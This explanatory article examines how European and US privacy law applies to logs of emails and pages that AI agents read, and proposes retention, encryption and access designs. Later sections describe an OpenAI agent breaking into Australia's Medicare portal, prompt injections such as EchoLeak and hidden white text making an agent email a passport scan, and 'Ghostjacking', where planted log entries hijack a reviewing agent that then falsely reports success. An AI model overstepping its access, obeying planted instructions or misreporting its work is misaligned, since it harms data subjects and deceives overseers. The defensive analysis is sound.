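Suppose an employee of a building firm asks an agent when a scaffolding company agreed to take down its scaffold. The agent searches the employee's inbox, reads 200 emails and finds the date in one of them. Forty people wrote the emails, which name another 110. The emails include a colleague's sick note, a job applicant's CV and a customer's bank details. Of the 151 people involved, only the employee chose to use the agent.

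If the firm captures the full context, its log holds all 200 emails. At 5 KB each, they take up about a megabyte, which costs almost nothing to store. But if 30 employees each ask five such questions a day, the agents read up to 30,000 emails a day. Even a store that keeps each message once would soon hold much of the firm's correspondence. Messages that employees had deleted from their inboxes would still be in the log. Anyone who broke into it would get mail from many inboxes.

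Logging only references reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A file name such as "Sick note J. Novak" in Microsoft's audit record for Copilot would reveal personal information even without the file's contents. An employer could also use the record to monitor its staff.

The emails are also personal data about the people who wrote them. In EDPS v SRB, decided in September 2025, the EU's highest court held that a personal opinion is closely linked to its author (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025). An email complaining about the scaffold is therefore information about its writer as well as anyone it names.

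### Who is responsible for the copies

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The building firm chose to use the agent and to log what it reads, so it is the controller for both activities.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), classes outside services as processors when they receive personal data as part of the controller's task. This would normally include the model provider, which receives the 200 emails as context. If the provider also uses the text for its own purposes, such as training or security, that use needs a separate justification. The AEPD expects controllers to check suppliers' terms for such uses, and to keep checking because the terms change.

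A company that sells inbox assistants to other businesses is usually a processor for its customers' mail, even though it runs the agent and keeps the log. It can store emails for incident investigations only on the customer's instructions. If it decides on its own to keep them, it becomes a controller for that use and has to meet a controller's duties towards people it has never dealt with.

Someone who runs an assistant such as OpenClaw on a laptop for private correspondence usually falls under the GDPR's exemption for personal and household activities. The exemption doesn't cover the companies that supply the model or host the assistant.

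### Security as a reason to keep the text

A controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is impractical here because the firm would have to ask 150 people, many of whom it can't contact. Security logs usually rely on legitimate interests instead. The AEPD describes the test for this basis as identifying the interest clearly, showing that the processing is necessary for it, and checking that people's own interests and rights do not override it.

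The interest in recording this material is security. EchoLeak showed that a single email can make an assistant disclose private data. The GDPR's preamble recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The AEPD applies the same limit to security processing in agent systems.

Whether a copy is necessary depends on what else the firm keeps, and the answer is much the same for data protection as for an investigation. If a tamper-proof mail archive already holds the messages, a second copy of the text is hard to justify. If the messages exist only in ordinary mailboxes, the firm has a good case for keeping its own copy.

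The last step weighs the firm's interest against those of the other 150 people. The scaffolding company's manager expects the firm to keep an email about a hire date, and a copy kept briefly in a log with restricted access adds little harm. The job applicant would probably not expect a monitoring company to hold the CV a year after the firm rejected the application. Limiting access and deleting the data early help the firm's case because they reduce the effect on people who gain nothing from the log.

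Security doesn't justify every later use of the log. An employer that searches it to find out which staff are looking for other jobs is using it for a new purpose, and so is a company that trains a model on it. Security also doesn't justify keeping all the text indefinitely in case some of it matters later. The strongest argument for capturing everything is that nobody can tell at the time which email is malicious, but that argument weakens as time passes without any sign of harm.

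### Reading less and deleting sooner

Under the data minimisation principle, a controller may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The easiest way to apply this to a log is to have the agent read less. If a narrower search returns 12 emails instead of 200, the log holds only those 12, and an investigator loses nothing because the log still contains everything the agent read.

The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. Downloading the list exposes every guest's details, whereas asking the organiser about one name does not. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office similarly argues in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a 2026 report on agents, that organisations shouldn't give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. That advice concerns what an agent may read, but the minimisation principle also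 covers the log.

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping personal data. A controller may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, and must be able to justify the period it chose. In a 2021 recommendation on logging, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, considers six months to a year suitable for most logs and accepts up to three years in some justified cases.

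The CNIL had in mind records of who opened, changed or deleted data, which contain much less than 200 complete emails. Its advice suits an agent's log of actions and references. A firm that relied on it to keep the full text for a year would be applying it too broadly, since the text exposes far more about people who aren't users of the system. The AI Act's six-month minimum will apply only to high-risk systems and does not expressly require firms to keep the text. The AEPD recommends separate deadlines for different categories of data, so a firm can delete the emails well before the record that the agent opened them.

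### Telling people who never used the agent

The 40 senders gave their information to the firm directly, so its ordinary privacy notice can cover them if it mentions the log. Article 14 of the GDPR applies to the 110 people whom others mentioned. The firm normally has a month to tell them what data it holds, where it came from, why it is using it and for how long. If people never find out, they can't exercise their rights over the data, and the ICO calls this "invisible processing".

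Article 14 exempts the firm from informing people who already have the information, and from informing anyone where doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The disproportionate-effort exemption fits the inbox well. To write to everyone named in the emails, the firm would have to work out who "Jana from the council" is and find her address, which means collecting more data about her than it had before.

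A controller that relies on this exemption still has to protect people's interests, for instance by publishing the information. The building firm could put a notice on its website saying that its agents read incoming mail and that it keeps copies for a stated period to investigate incidents, and explaining how to object. Few of the 110 will read the notice, but anyone who suspects the firm has their data can use it to find out what the firm does and how to object.

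Operators could easily miss the duty in EDPS v SRB to tell people about recipients of their data who can't identify them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and its privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The court held that the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them at that time, not on whether the recipient can. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR has the same definition of personal data. A firm that sends coded or hashed logs to a monitoring company should therefore name that kind of recipient in its notice.

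### Sick notes and other special categories

The GDPR's special categories of data include information on health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits storing or using such data unless one of the listed exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not among them. The firm's interest in security is therefore not enough to justify storing the colleague's sick note in its log.

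Some exceptions could cover parts of the log. People may have given explicit consent or have plainly made the information public themselves, as a politician does with party membership. Employment law may require the firm to keep the sick note in its personnel files, but that requirement doesn't obviously extend to an agent's log. The exception for legal claims covers data the firm needs to bring or defend a claim, which helps after an incident but doesn't suit routine capture.

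In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. One sick note among 200 emails could therefore affect whether it is legal to store any of them.

The personal data of people who appear in the material is the weakest point in the legal case for full capture in Europe. The ICO warns that agents may come across special category data unexpectedly while pursuing open-ended goals, so a firm can't assume that a harmless question will keep such data out of the log. It can keep agents out of the mailboxes most likely to hold such data, like the personnel department's, and log only references and hashes where agents have to read it. This leaves investigators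 with less evidence if something goes wrong there.

### Access, correction and erasure

Anyone can ask the firm whether it holds data about them and obtain a copy. The firm has one month to respond, and can extend this by two more months for complex requests. The AEPD insists that an organisation design its agent's memory and logs so that it can meet these requests. If the job applicant asks, the firm has to search the log as well as the mailbox, and remove other people's details from the copy where disclosing them would harm those people's rights. A log that holds only hashes can't be searched by name, and the GDPR doesn't require a controller to collect extra identifying data just to answer such requests.

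People can also have inaccurate data corrected, and a good log helps with this. The ICO describes a lettings company whose AI agent judges a potential tenant using incorrect information. If the agent drew on many sources, the company may be unable to trace the error. A log that labels each passage with its source would show which document to correct and which decisions relied on it.

The log itself needs different treatment, because a false statement in it is evidence of what misled the agent. If the log shows that an email wrongly called the tenant a bad payer, the company should add a correction beside the entry and leave the logged email unchanged. Otherwise nobody could later show the tenant why the agent turned down the application.

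The right to erasure applies when a controller no longer needs the data, or when a person objects and the controller has no overriding grounds to keep processing it. If the applicant asks the firm to delete the CV, the firm should normally delete the log's copy too.

An incident can give the firm grounds to refuse erasure. Suppose one of the 200 emails contained a planted instruction, and the agent forwarded the customer's bank details to a stranger. The GDPR lets a controller refuse erasure where it needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The customer may sue the firm, and the firm may sue whoever sent the email. The attacker also has rights over their own personal data, but this exemption should let the firm refuse a request to erase the message.

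The firm can reasonably keep all 200 emails from that one task, because a re-run test needs everything the model received. It should limit access to the people handling the dispute and delete the emails once the dispute ends. The exemption doesn't cover the logs of other tasks. Almost any record might become relevant to some future claim, so extending the exemption that far would leave almost nothing of the right to erasure.

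### What the Spanish and UK authorities say about agent logs

The AEPD's guide discusses logs in the most depth, treating them as a kind of shadow memory that can protect people or harm them. Logs let an organisation audit what an agent did and deter abuse. They can also lead to excessive surveillance of users, leak, or end up as training data. The AEPD distinguishes a risk, which may never happen, from a certain impact. Recording all of a person's communications affects that person's rights even if nobody misuses the recording, so an operator can't defend full capture just by showing that its log is secure.

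The AEPD's guide advises a "no log" policy for components that serve several purposes, such as a shared language model, because they gather data about many people in one place. These components should record where a request came from and its type, but not its content. For the system as a whole, however, the guide recommends recording the inputs that led to a decision, the intermediate data and the randomness settings, so that the organisation can use them to repeat the decision. These records are close to what an investigator needs for a re-run test.

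The two are compatible if the content goes into a separate log for each purpose, under the controller's own policies. The building firm would ask its model provider not to retain the emails and would keep its own copies in a store used only for the inbox agent. The drawback is that the provider would have no backup copy if the firm's log failed.

The ICO's report is more tentative and is explicitly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. The ICO stresses that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy, and lists collecting more personal data than a task needs among the new risks. It doesn't say how much of what an agent reads an organisation should keep, or for how long.

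It does suggest that organisations may need a separate system, possibly another agent, to monitor logs and step in when necessary. That would help with logs too large for people to read, but a monitoring agent would read the same 200 emails, including the planted instruction. It would need protection against injection, and its own log could also contain the sick note.

Ezell and colleagues want developers to store complete inputs and outputs by default, but they leave the question of how to balance investigation against privacy to future work.

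### Whether a hash is personal data

An email address can be recovered from an ordinary hash by guessing, just as a phone number can. Combining 10,000 first names, 100,000 surnames and 100 common email providers gives 100 billion addresses of the form first name, dot, surname. A graphics processor computing ten billion hashes a second would try them all in ten seconds. The contents of a whole email message are much harder to guess from a hash, but anyone who has the message can confirm that the hash matches it.

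In EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice rejected the view that coded data are always personal data for everyone. Data are personal for a particular holder if that holder has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. According to the judgment, reproduced on Lexploria, this depends on cost, time and available technology. A method is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort.

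The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which could still link the codes to the commenters. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not reverse the coding or identify the commenters in other ways, such as by cross-checking other information. The court added that data can become personal again, for the holder as well as the recipient, when the holder passes them to someone who can link them to a person.

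The judgment didn't concern hashes, but its reasoning gives fairly clear answers for most entries in an agent's log.

| What the hash covers | For the operator | For an outside auditor who has only the hash |
|---|---|---|
| An email address, without a key | Personal | Probably personal, because the auditor can guess the address |
| An email address, with a secret key | Personal while the operator has the key | Probably not, if the auditor can't get the key |
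| A long email that is still in the mailbox | Personal | Probably not, unless the auditor can get the email |
| A long email after the operator has deleted every copy | Probably not, if nothing else in the log points to the sender | Probably not |

Replacing emails with hashes therefore doesn't take the building firm's log outside the GDPR while the emails remain in its mailboxes. It does reduce what a thief would learn from the log. After an erasure request, the remaining hash may also cease to be personal data, but only if the firm deletes the original email too and the log entry doesn't contain the sender's address.

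Sharing hashes can reveal who wrote to the firm. Suppose the building firm sends its list of hashes to other companies so they can check whether their agents read the same malicious email. A company that received one of the same messages can match the hash and learn that the sender also wrote to the building firm. Sharing only the hashes of messages already identified as attacks avoids most of this disclosure.

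The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, had wanted a stricter reading. Its draft guidelines on pseudonymisation, from January 2025, treat coded data as personal if the controller or anyone else could reasonably combine them with the information needed to identify people. In the SRB case, it warned that the lower court's approach would let organisations remove data from the law's protection by passing them on in coded form. The Court of Justice's rule on onward transfers partly addresses that concern. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) describes the resulting approach as contextual. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the EDPB's later draft guidelines on anonymisation accept that the same data may be personal for one organisation and not for an independent recipient.

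### The proposed change to the definition

The European Commission has proposed writing a version of this test into the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the wording in National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in February 2026 that this definition was narrower than the court's ruling, especially on later recipients.

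The difference would matter to operators that share logs. Under the court's approach, an auditor that can't identify anyone from a set of hashes still has to consider who it passes them to. The Commission's text would let the auditor treat the hashes as non-personal even if the next recipient might be able to identify people from them.

On 21 October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a position that would keep the current definition of personal data and add a new Article 25a explaining when coded data are personal. The campaign group noyb argues that under this text, identifiers such as user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. This could happen even if the definition stays the same, because an explanation of who counts as identifiable can narrow the law.

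The Council's position would also lighten the duty to inform people in low-risk situations and make it easier for organisations to refuse abusive access requests. According to noyb, a separate article would presume that companies using or training AI have an overriding legitimate interest. It's not clear whether this presumption would cover a log kept as evidence, since the log records what an AI system did but isn't needed to run it.

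None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October that negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has agreed its own position. For now, operators have to work with the existing definition and the court's interpretation of it.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

A court can order an operator to hand over its log, even if the operator planned to use it only for incidents. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement, and wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of its output to users. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy commitments, but District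 Judge Sidney Stein let it stand.

The order also applied to customers who used OpenAI's models through its API, unless they had a zero data retention agreement. A company that ran agents this way and relied on OpenAI's 30-day deletion period could no longer promise its own customers that their text would be deleted after a month. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

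The publishers then asked for the conversations themselves. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that almost all of the conversations were unrelated to the case. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The people whose chats were in the sample were not parties to the lawsuit, and neither were the people they had written about.

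An agent's log would be harder to hand over safely than a chat log. Removing account names and phone numbers from a chat is relatively simple, but in a long email thread about a scaffold at a particular address, the facts alone can identify everyone involved. Any operator that keeps full text could face a request for it from a former employee, a competitor or a publisher that suspects copying, although the publishers' case concerned a model provider and American rules on evidence allow unusually broad demands.

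Once a court orders an operator to preserve a log, the operator must keep the contents regardless of its stated purpose for the log or its deletion schedule. It cannot hand over text that it deleted on its normal schedule before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit. An operator in the EU that receives an American order must also comply with the GDPR's rules on sending data abroad.

### How California differs

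The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. California's Consumer Privacy Act is among the strictest state laws, but it covers only businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or trade in personal data, so it might not cover a small building firm. Businesses it does cover need no legal basis before they collect data, but what they collect and keep must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to their purpose.

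People named in other people's emails have much weaker rights in California. The state's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person asking, so the 110 people whom others mentioned generally couldn't have those passages deleted. A business can also refuse deletion where it reasonably needs the data for security. If it collects someone's data indirectly, it usually doesn't have to notify them at the time, as long as it doesn't sell or share the data. The law doesn't cover information that a person has lawfully made public, which removes most of the problem for captured web pages.

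Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned companies in 2024 that hashing an identifier such as an email address doesn't make it anonymous, because a company can still use the hash to recognise and track the person.

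## Choosing what to keep, for how long and who may read it

An investigator wants everything an agent read kept for as long as possible, but people named in emails the agent read are better off if the operator deletes them soon. The operator can largely satisfy both by splitting the record in two. For each item the agent reads, the operator keeps a short log entry, containing none of the item's text, for a year or more. It stores the text itself separately, in encrypted form, and deletes most of it within weeks or months.

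### A sample log entry

Suppose the hotel agent opened the page with the white text at step 45 of its task. The entry might look like this, with shortened hashes:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source address | `https://hotel.example/rooms/12` |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Capture point | Bytes received by the fetch tool; final context of the next model call |
| Hash of the raw item | `9f2c…e1` |
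| Hash of the text shown to the model | `47ab…0d` |
| Pointer to the stored copy | `store/8841` (raw), `store/8842` (text) |
| Changes applied | Extraction tool 3.2; cut to 32,000 characters; no redaction |
| Step number | 45 |
| Retention class | Ordinary |

An investigator can use the list of changes to check what happened between the two hashes. They run version 3.2 of the extraction tool on the raw copy, cut the result at 32,000 characters and hash it. If the new hash doesn't match the second one, some other step altered the text on its way to the model.

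A real entry also needs identifiers for the task and the tool call, both unique across the log. Ezell and colleagues would add anonymised identifiers for the user and the session, and an identifier for the model or component involved.

Each action the agent takes also needs an entry recording the tool, the target and the outcome. These entries become more important after the operator deletes the retrieved text, because an investigator could still see that the agent emailed a stranger at step 46, even if nobody could read the page that prompted it.

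### Full copies for weeks, entries for years

The retention class sets the deletion date. The periods below are only examples.

| Retention class | When it applies | Full text | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The agent only read material and answered a question | 30 days | 1 year |
| Extended | The agent sent a message, made a payment, deleted something, ran commands or used someone's login | 180 days | 2 years |
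| Restricted | The material comes from a source such as the personnel department's mailbox | None | 1 year |
| Hold | Someone suspects an incident | Until the case closes | Until the case closes |

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete inputs and outputs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. They suggest keeping them longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, such as for agents that help with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's accounts, or view content about weapons. They don't recommend a specific number of days.

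Two of the same researchers had been more cautious a year earlier. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) discussed activity logs as one of several ways to find out how people use agents. They noted that a company serving an agent may choose not to store the agent's inputs out of respect for users' privacy, and that measures like activity logs can be costly. They thought governing agents required such measures, but wanted more research before anyone adopted them. Their privacy concern applies even more strongly to people who never chose to use the agent. Storing text is cheap, so most of the cost is probably in searching and protecting it.

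The software can't settle a page's class when it arrives, because the agent hasn't acted on it yet. The hotel page is first classed as ordinary. When the agent emails an attachment one step later, the software moves everything the agent has read in that task to the extended class. It records the change as a new entry, which leaves the old entries and their chain of hashes intact.

Automatic rules should only lengthen a retention period. If the agent could shorten one, an attacker who had hijacked the agent could have the evidence deleted early.

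### Automatic holds

A hold suspends deletion. Software should start one as soon as a user complains, a detector flags something the agent read, or an outsider reports suspicious activity. A newly announced flaw in a product the agent relies on is another good reason to start one. If the hold waits until someone has established the facts, the text may already have been deleted.

The hold should cover the whole task, including the work of sub-agents and any memory files the agent loaded. The software can also search the log for the suspect item's hash and hold every other task in which an agent read that item. If an attacker sent the same email to 30 employees, one complaint would protect the evidence in all 30 cases, provided the hash covers the message body and not the delivery details specific to each recipient.

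When an alarm automatically puts a hold on deleting captured text, the hold should expire after, say, 14 days unless a person confirms it. The software then deletes the text if its normal deletion date has passed. Without this limit, false alarms would fill the store with other people's data, and an attacker could set them off on purpose.

### When the harm comes to light too late

This design is weak against harm that nobody notices until after the operator has deleted the text. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

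| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

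OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of its agents' training and evaluation runs, so it must still have had records from June. With a 30-day limit and no hold, the full text would have been deleted more than three weeks before the date by which OpenAI had documented the breach. With a 90-day limit, the text would have survived only if someone had placed a hold by mid-September. Anyone who waited for the prime minister's office before requesting a hold would have been two days too late.

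In another case, a 90-day limit would have removed the records before OpenAI knew it needed them. Its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June, but the company discovered this only on 29 September, at least 91 days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. A 180-day limit would have covered both cases. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported on 6 October that OpenAI is now checking agent tests back to November 2025. By then, a 180-day limit would have removed everything from before 9 April.

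Although the accounts of the Medicare breach don't blame planted content, the text the agent received still matters because it shows how much the agent took. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. The log entries would show that the agent had reached the portal, and when, which is enough to warn the agency. But to check OpenAI's statement, an investigator would need the portal's replies or the agency's own server records.

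An operator can't rely on the victim to raise the alarm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said OpenAI had delayed telling those affected because it wanted more facts, and had learned that it is better to inform them with partial information. Operators should also place holds on records when they have only partial information.

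Searching old records can cost far more than keeping them. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, partly with its own models. At Amazon's standard rate for object storage, keeping 50 petabytes would cost about $1.15 million a month, or $38,000 a day. OpenAI's actual storage costs may be quite different, but the gap suggests that operators benefit greatly from small, searchable entries that show which runs are worth reading in full.

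EchoLeak is a useful second test of retention limits, because Aim Labs published it on 11 June 2025, months after telling Microsoft. A customer searching that day for earlier attacks would have had stored text back to 13 December 2024 under a 180-day limit, but only to 12 May 2025 under a 30-day limit. The 30-day text would cover little or none of the period before Microsoft finished its patch.

Some harm takes even longer to appear. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens job applicants over a long period, whose bias might become apparent only when someone compares many companies. A 180-day limit would be too short to catch this, but the applications contain too much personal data to keep in the agent's log for years. An employer that already keeps applications in its personnel system can log a reference to the exact version of each application and let that system's deletion rules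 apply.

An operator can reduce the losses by scanning the text again just before deleting it, because its detection software may by then recognise tricks that were unknown when the agent read the page. This would help with attacks like EchoLeak, but not with the outdated wiki page that led to the payroll shutdown.

### Redaction at capture

Some operators remove personal data before they store anything. This protects people if the log leaks, but can also destroy the evidence.

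The white text contained an instruction to send the passport scan to a particular email address, and the agent followed it. An investigator could normally match the address on the page to the one in the tool call. If the software replaces every email address in the log with "[email]", the investigator can't tell whether the two addresses were the same.

The re-run test also stops working. The model would receive an instruction to send the scan to "[email]", which isn't an address, so it might never send anything. The investigator could wrongly conclude that the page was harmless.

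Software that removes passwords and access keys may also remove encoded instructions, because it often searches for long strings of random-looking characters, and an instruction in base64 looks much the same.

It is better to store the full text encrypted and redact the copies that people read. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar split for incident reports. The report contains a redacted log, or only the parts that reveal nothing sensitive, and the developer keeps the complete version for investigators who ask for it.

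The redacted copy is more useful if the software replaces each address with its own label, such as "EMAIL-7", wherever the address appears. A reviewer can then see that the page and the tool call contain the same address without learning what it is. The table linking labels to addresses stays in the encrypted store, and an investigator uses it to restore the original text for a re-run.

Working passwords, access keys and card numbers are an exception, because a thief could use them at once. The software can remove these at capture and record the position, length and keyed hash of each. If the same password later appears in an outgoing message, the keyed hash is enough to show the match. The "changes applied" field should list every removal and the version of the rules that caused it.

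### Deleting the key to delete the text

Deleting a file often leaves copies in backups. Some operators also use write-once storage, which nobody can alter before a set date, so that neither a hijacked agent nor the operator can tamper with the evidence. That makes it hard to delete one person's email on request.

Encryption under a separate key for each item solves both problems:

1. When an item arrives, the software creates a random key, encrypts the item with it and saves only the encrypted version.
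2. It saves the key in a separate key store outside the write-once storage.
3. When the retention period ends, or someone validly asks for erasure, the software deletes the key. The encrypted copies remain, but nobody can read them.

At 32 bytes each, the keys for 50 items in each of a million tasks would fill 1.6 GB, about a thousandth of the space the text needs.

Content-addressed storage complicates deletion because several tasks may share one copy of a page. The software can encrypt the page and give each task its own encrypted copy of the page's key. When an ordinary task expires, the software deletes only that task's copy of the key, so the page stays readable for a task that is on hold. To meet an erasure request, it has to delete every copy of the key, unless the operator has legal grounds to keep the page for a particular case.

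Deleting the key doesn't affect readable copies elsewhere, such as an investigator's download or a search index. If backups of the key store last 90 days, an item with a 30-day limit is recoverable for up to 120 days. Any hash in the log also survives and may still be personal data.

The key store is also a weak spot, because an attacker who can't alter the write-once storage could make all the text unreadable by deleting the keys. The operator should keep a second copy of the keys under different administrators, and a hold should prevent deletion in both places. Delaying any bulk deletion by a few days gives someone time to stop it.

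### Who may open the text

Most people who work with the log never need to read a page or an email. The operator can therefore divide access by role.

| Role | Can read | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | Log entries and detector warnings | Place a hold |
| Investigator | The full text of tasks in an open case | Run re-run tests |
| Approver, such as a privacy or legal officer | The reason for the request | Open and close cases, confirm and lift holds |
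| Deletion software | Retention classes and dates | Delete expired keys |
| Agents doing ordinary work | Nothing in the log or the store | Nothing |

In the hotel case, a member of the security staff would see that the agent had opened an unfamiliar address and sent an attachment to a stranger a minute later. They would place a hold and ask for a case. The approver would open one for that task, and the investigator would receive the keys to it but still could not read the emails that colleagues' agents had read that week.

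Each time someone opens an item, the software should log their name and the case number. This discourages people from searching the store for anything unrelated to a case. Nobody should be able to approve their own request. In a firm too small to separate these roles, an outside lawyer could approve requests.

Outside investigators sometimes need access to the agent as well as the text. Ezell and colleagues suggest that, for severe incidents, developers offer them the same model version and scaffold, either on site or through a special interface. An accused supplier could ask for an independent expert to get this access, so that the operator isn't the only one who can run the test.

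### Planted instructions in the log

Operators increasingly use AI to search logs that are too long for people to read, as OpenAI is doing with its 50 petabytes. A planted instruction that hijacked the original agent can also hijack the AI that reads it in the log.

Tenet Security, which sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated this kind of attack in August 2026 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that the attacker sends a website a request containing an instruction. The firewall blocks the request and logs it word for word. When an analyst asks an AI agent to review the event, the agent reads the instruction and carries it out with its own permissions. In the demonstration, the agent redirected the organisation's web domain to the attacker and reported the problem as solved.

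By Tenet's own figures, this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. Other researchers describe the same weakness. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the same conference, Seymour points out that attackers write much of what security agents read. They could use this to trigger actions, suppress warnings or start decoy investigations. The white text on the hotel page could persuade an AI reviewer investigating the incident that the page was harmless.

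Filters aren't enough, since the ones that *LogJack* (2026) tested on incoming text missed instructions in cloud logs. Pandey (2026) concludes in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that security assistants should treat raw log content as hostile input.

Keeping entries separate from the text helps here, since an AI tool that reads only the entries never sees the page. But outsiders write some of the fields in an entry. A web address, a file name or an email sender's display name can contain a whole sentence. The logging software should limit the length of these fields and mark them as untrusted.

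When a model has to read the stored text itself, the software should put the text between markers that include a random string, so that an attacker can't guess the closing marker and fake the end of the evidence. It should also label the text as evidence and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. This makes the model less likely to obey them but doesn't rule it out.

The operator has to limit what an agent reading captured text could do if it were hijacked. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends that agents reading logs have read-only access and their own identity with as few permissions as possible, and that a person approve any high-impact change. The agent should also have no internet access. It may start a hold, but never lift one or shorten a retention period.

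The reader's report can spread the attack. In another of Tenet's demonstrations, one AI tool adopted a fake repair from an attacker's report and passed it to a coding agent, which trusted the first tool and ran the attacker's code. A reader that can return only passage numbers and a category from a fixed list is much less able to pass on an instruction. A person can then look up the passages.

Opening the saved hotel page in an ordinary browser may run its scripts, and loading any images from the attacker's server would reveal that someone is investigating. Investigators should view the source as plain text on a machine without a network connection. Antivirus software on that machine may delete a malicious attachment as soon as they decrypt it, so they should work from a copy.

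The re-run test is the only case in which the investigator wants the model to be free to obey the planted text. The model needs to receive that text exactly as the original agent did, without warnings or extra markers that could change the result. The machine running the test should hold no working passwords or access keys.
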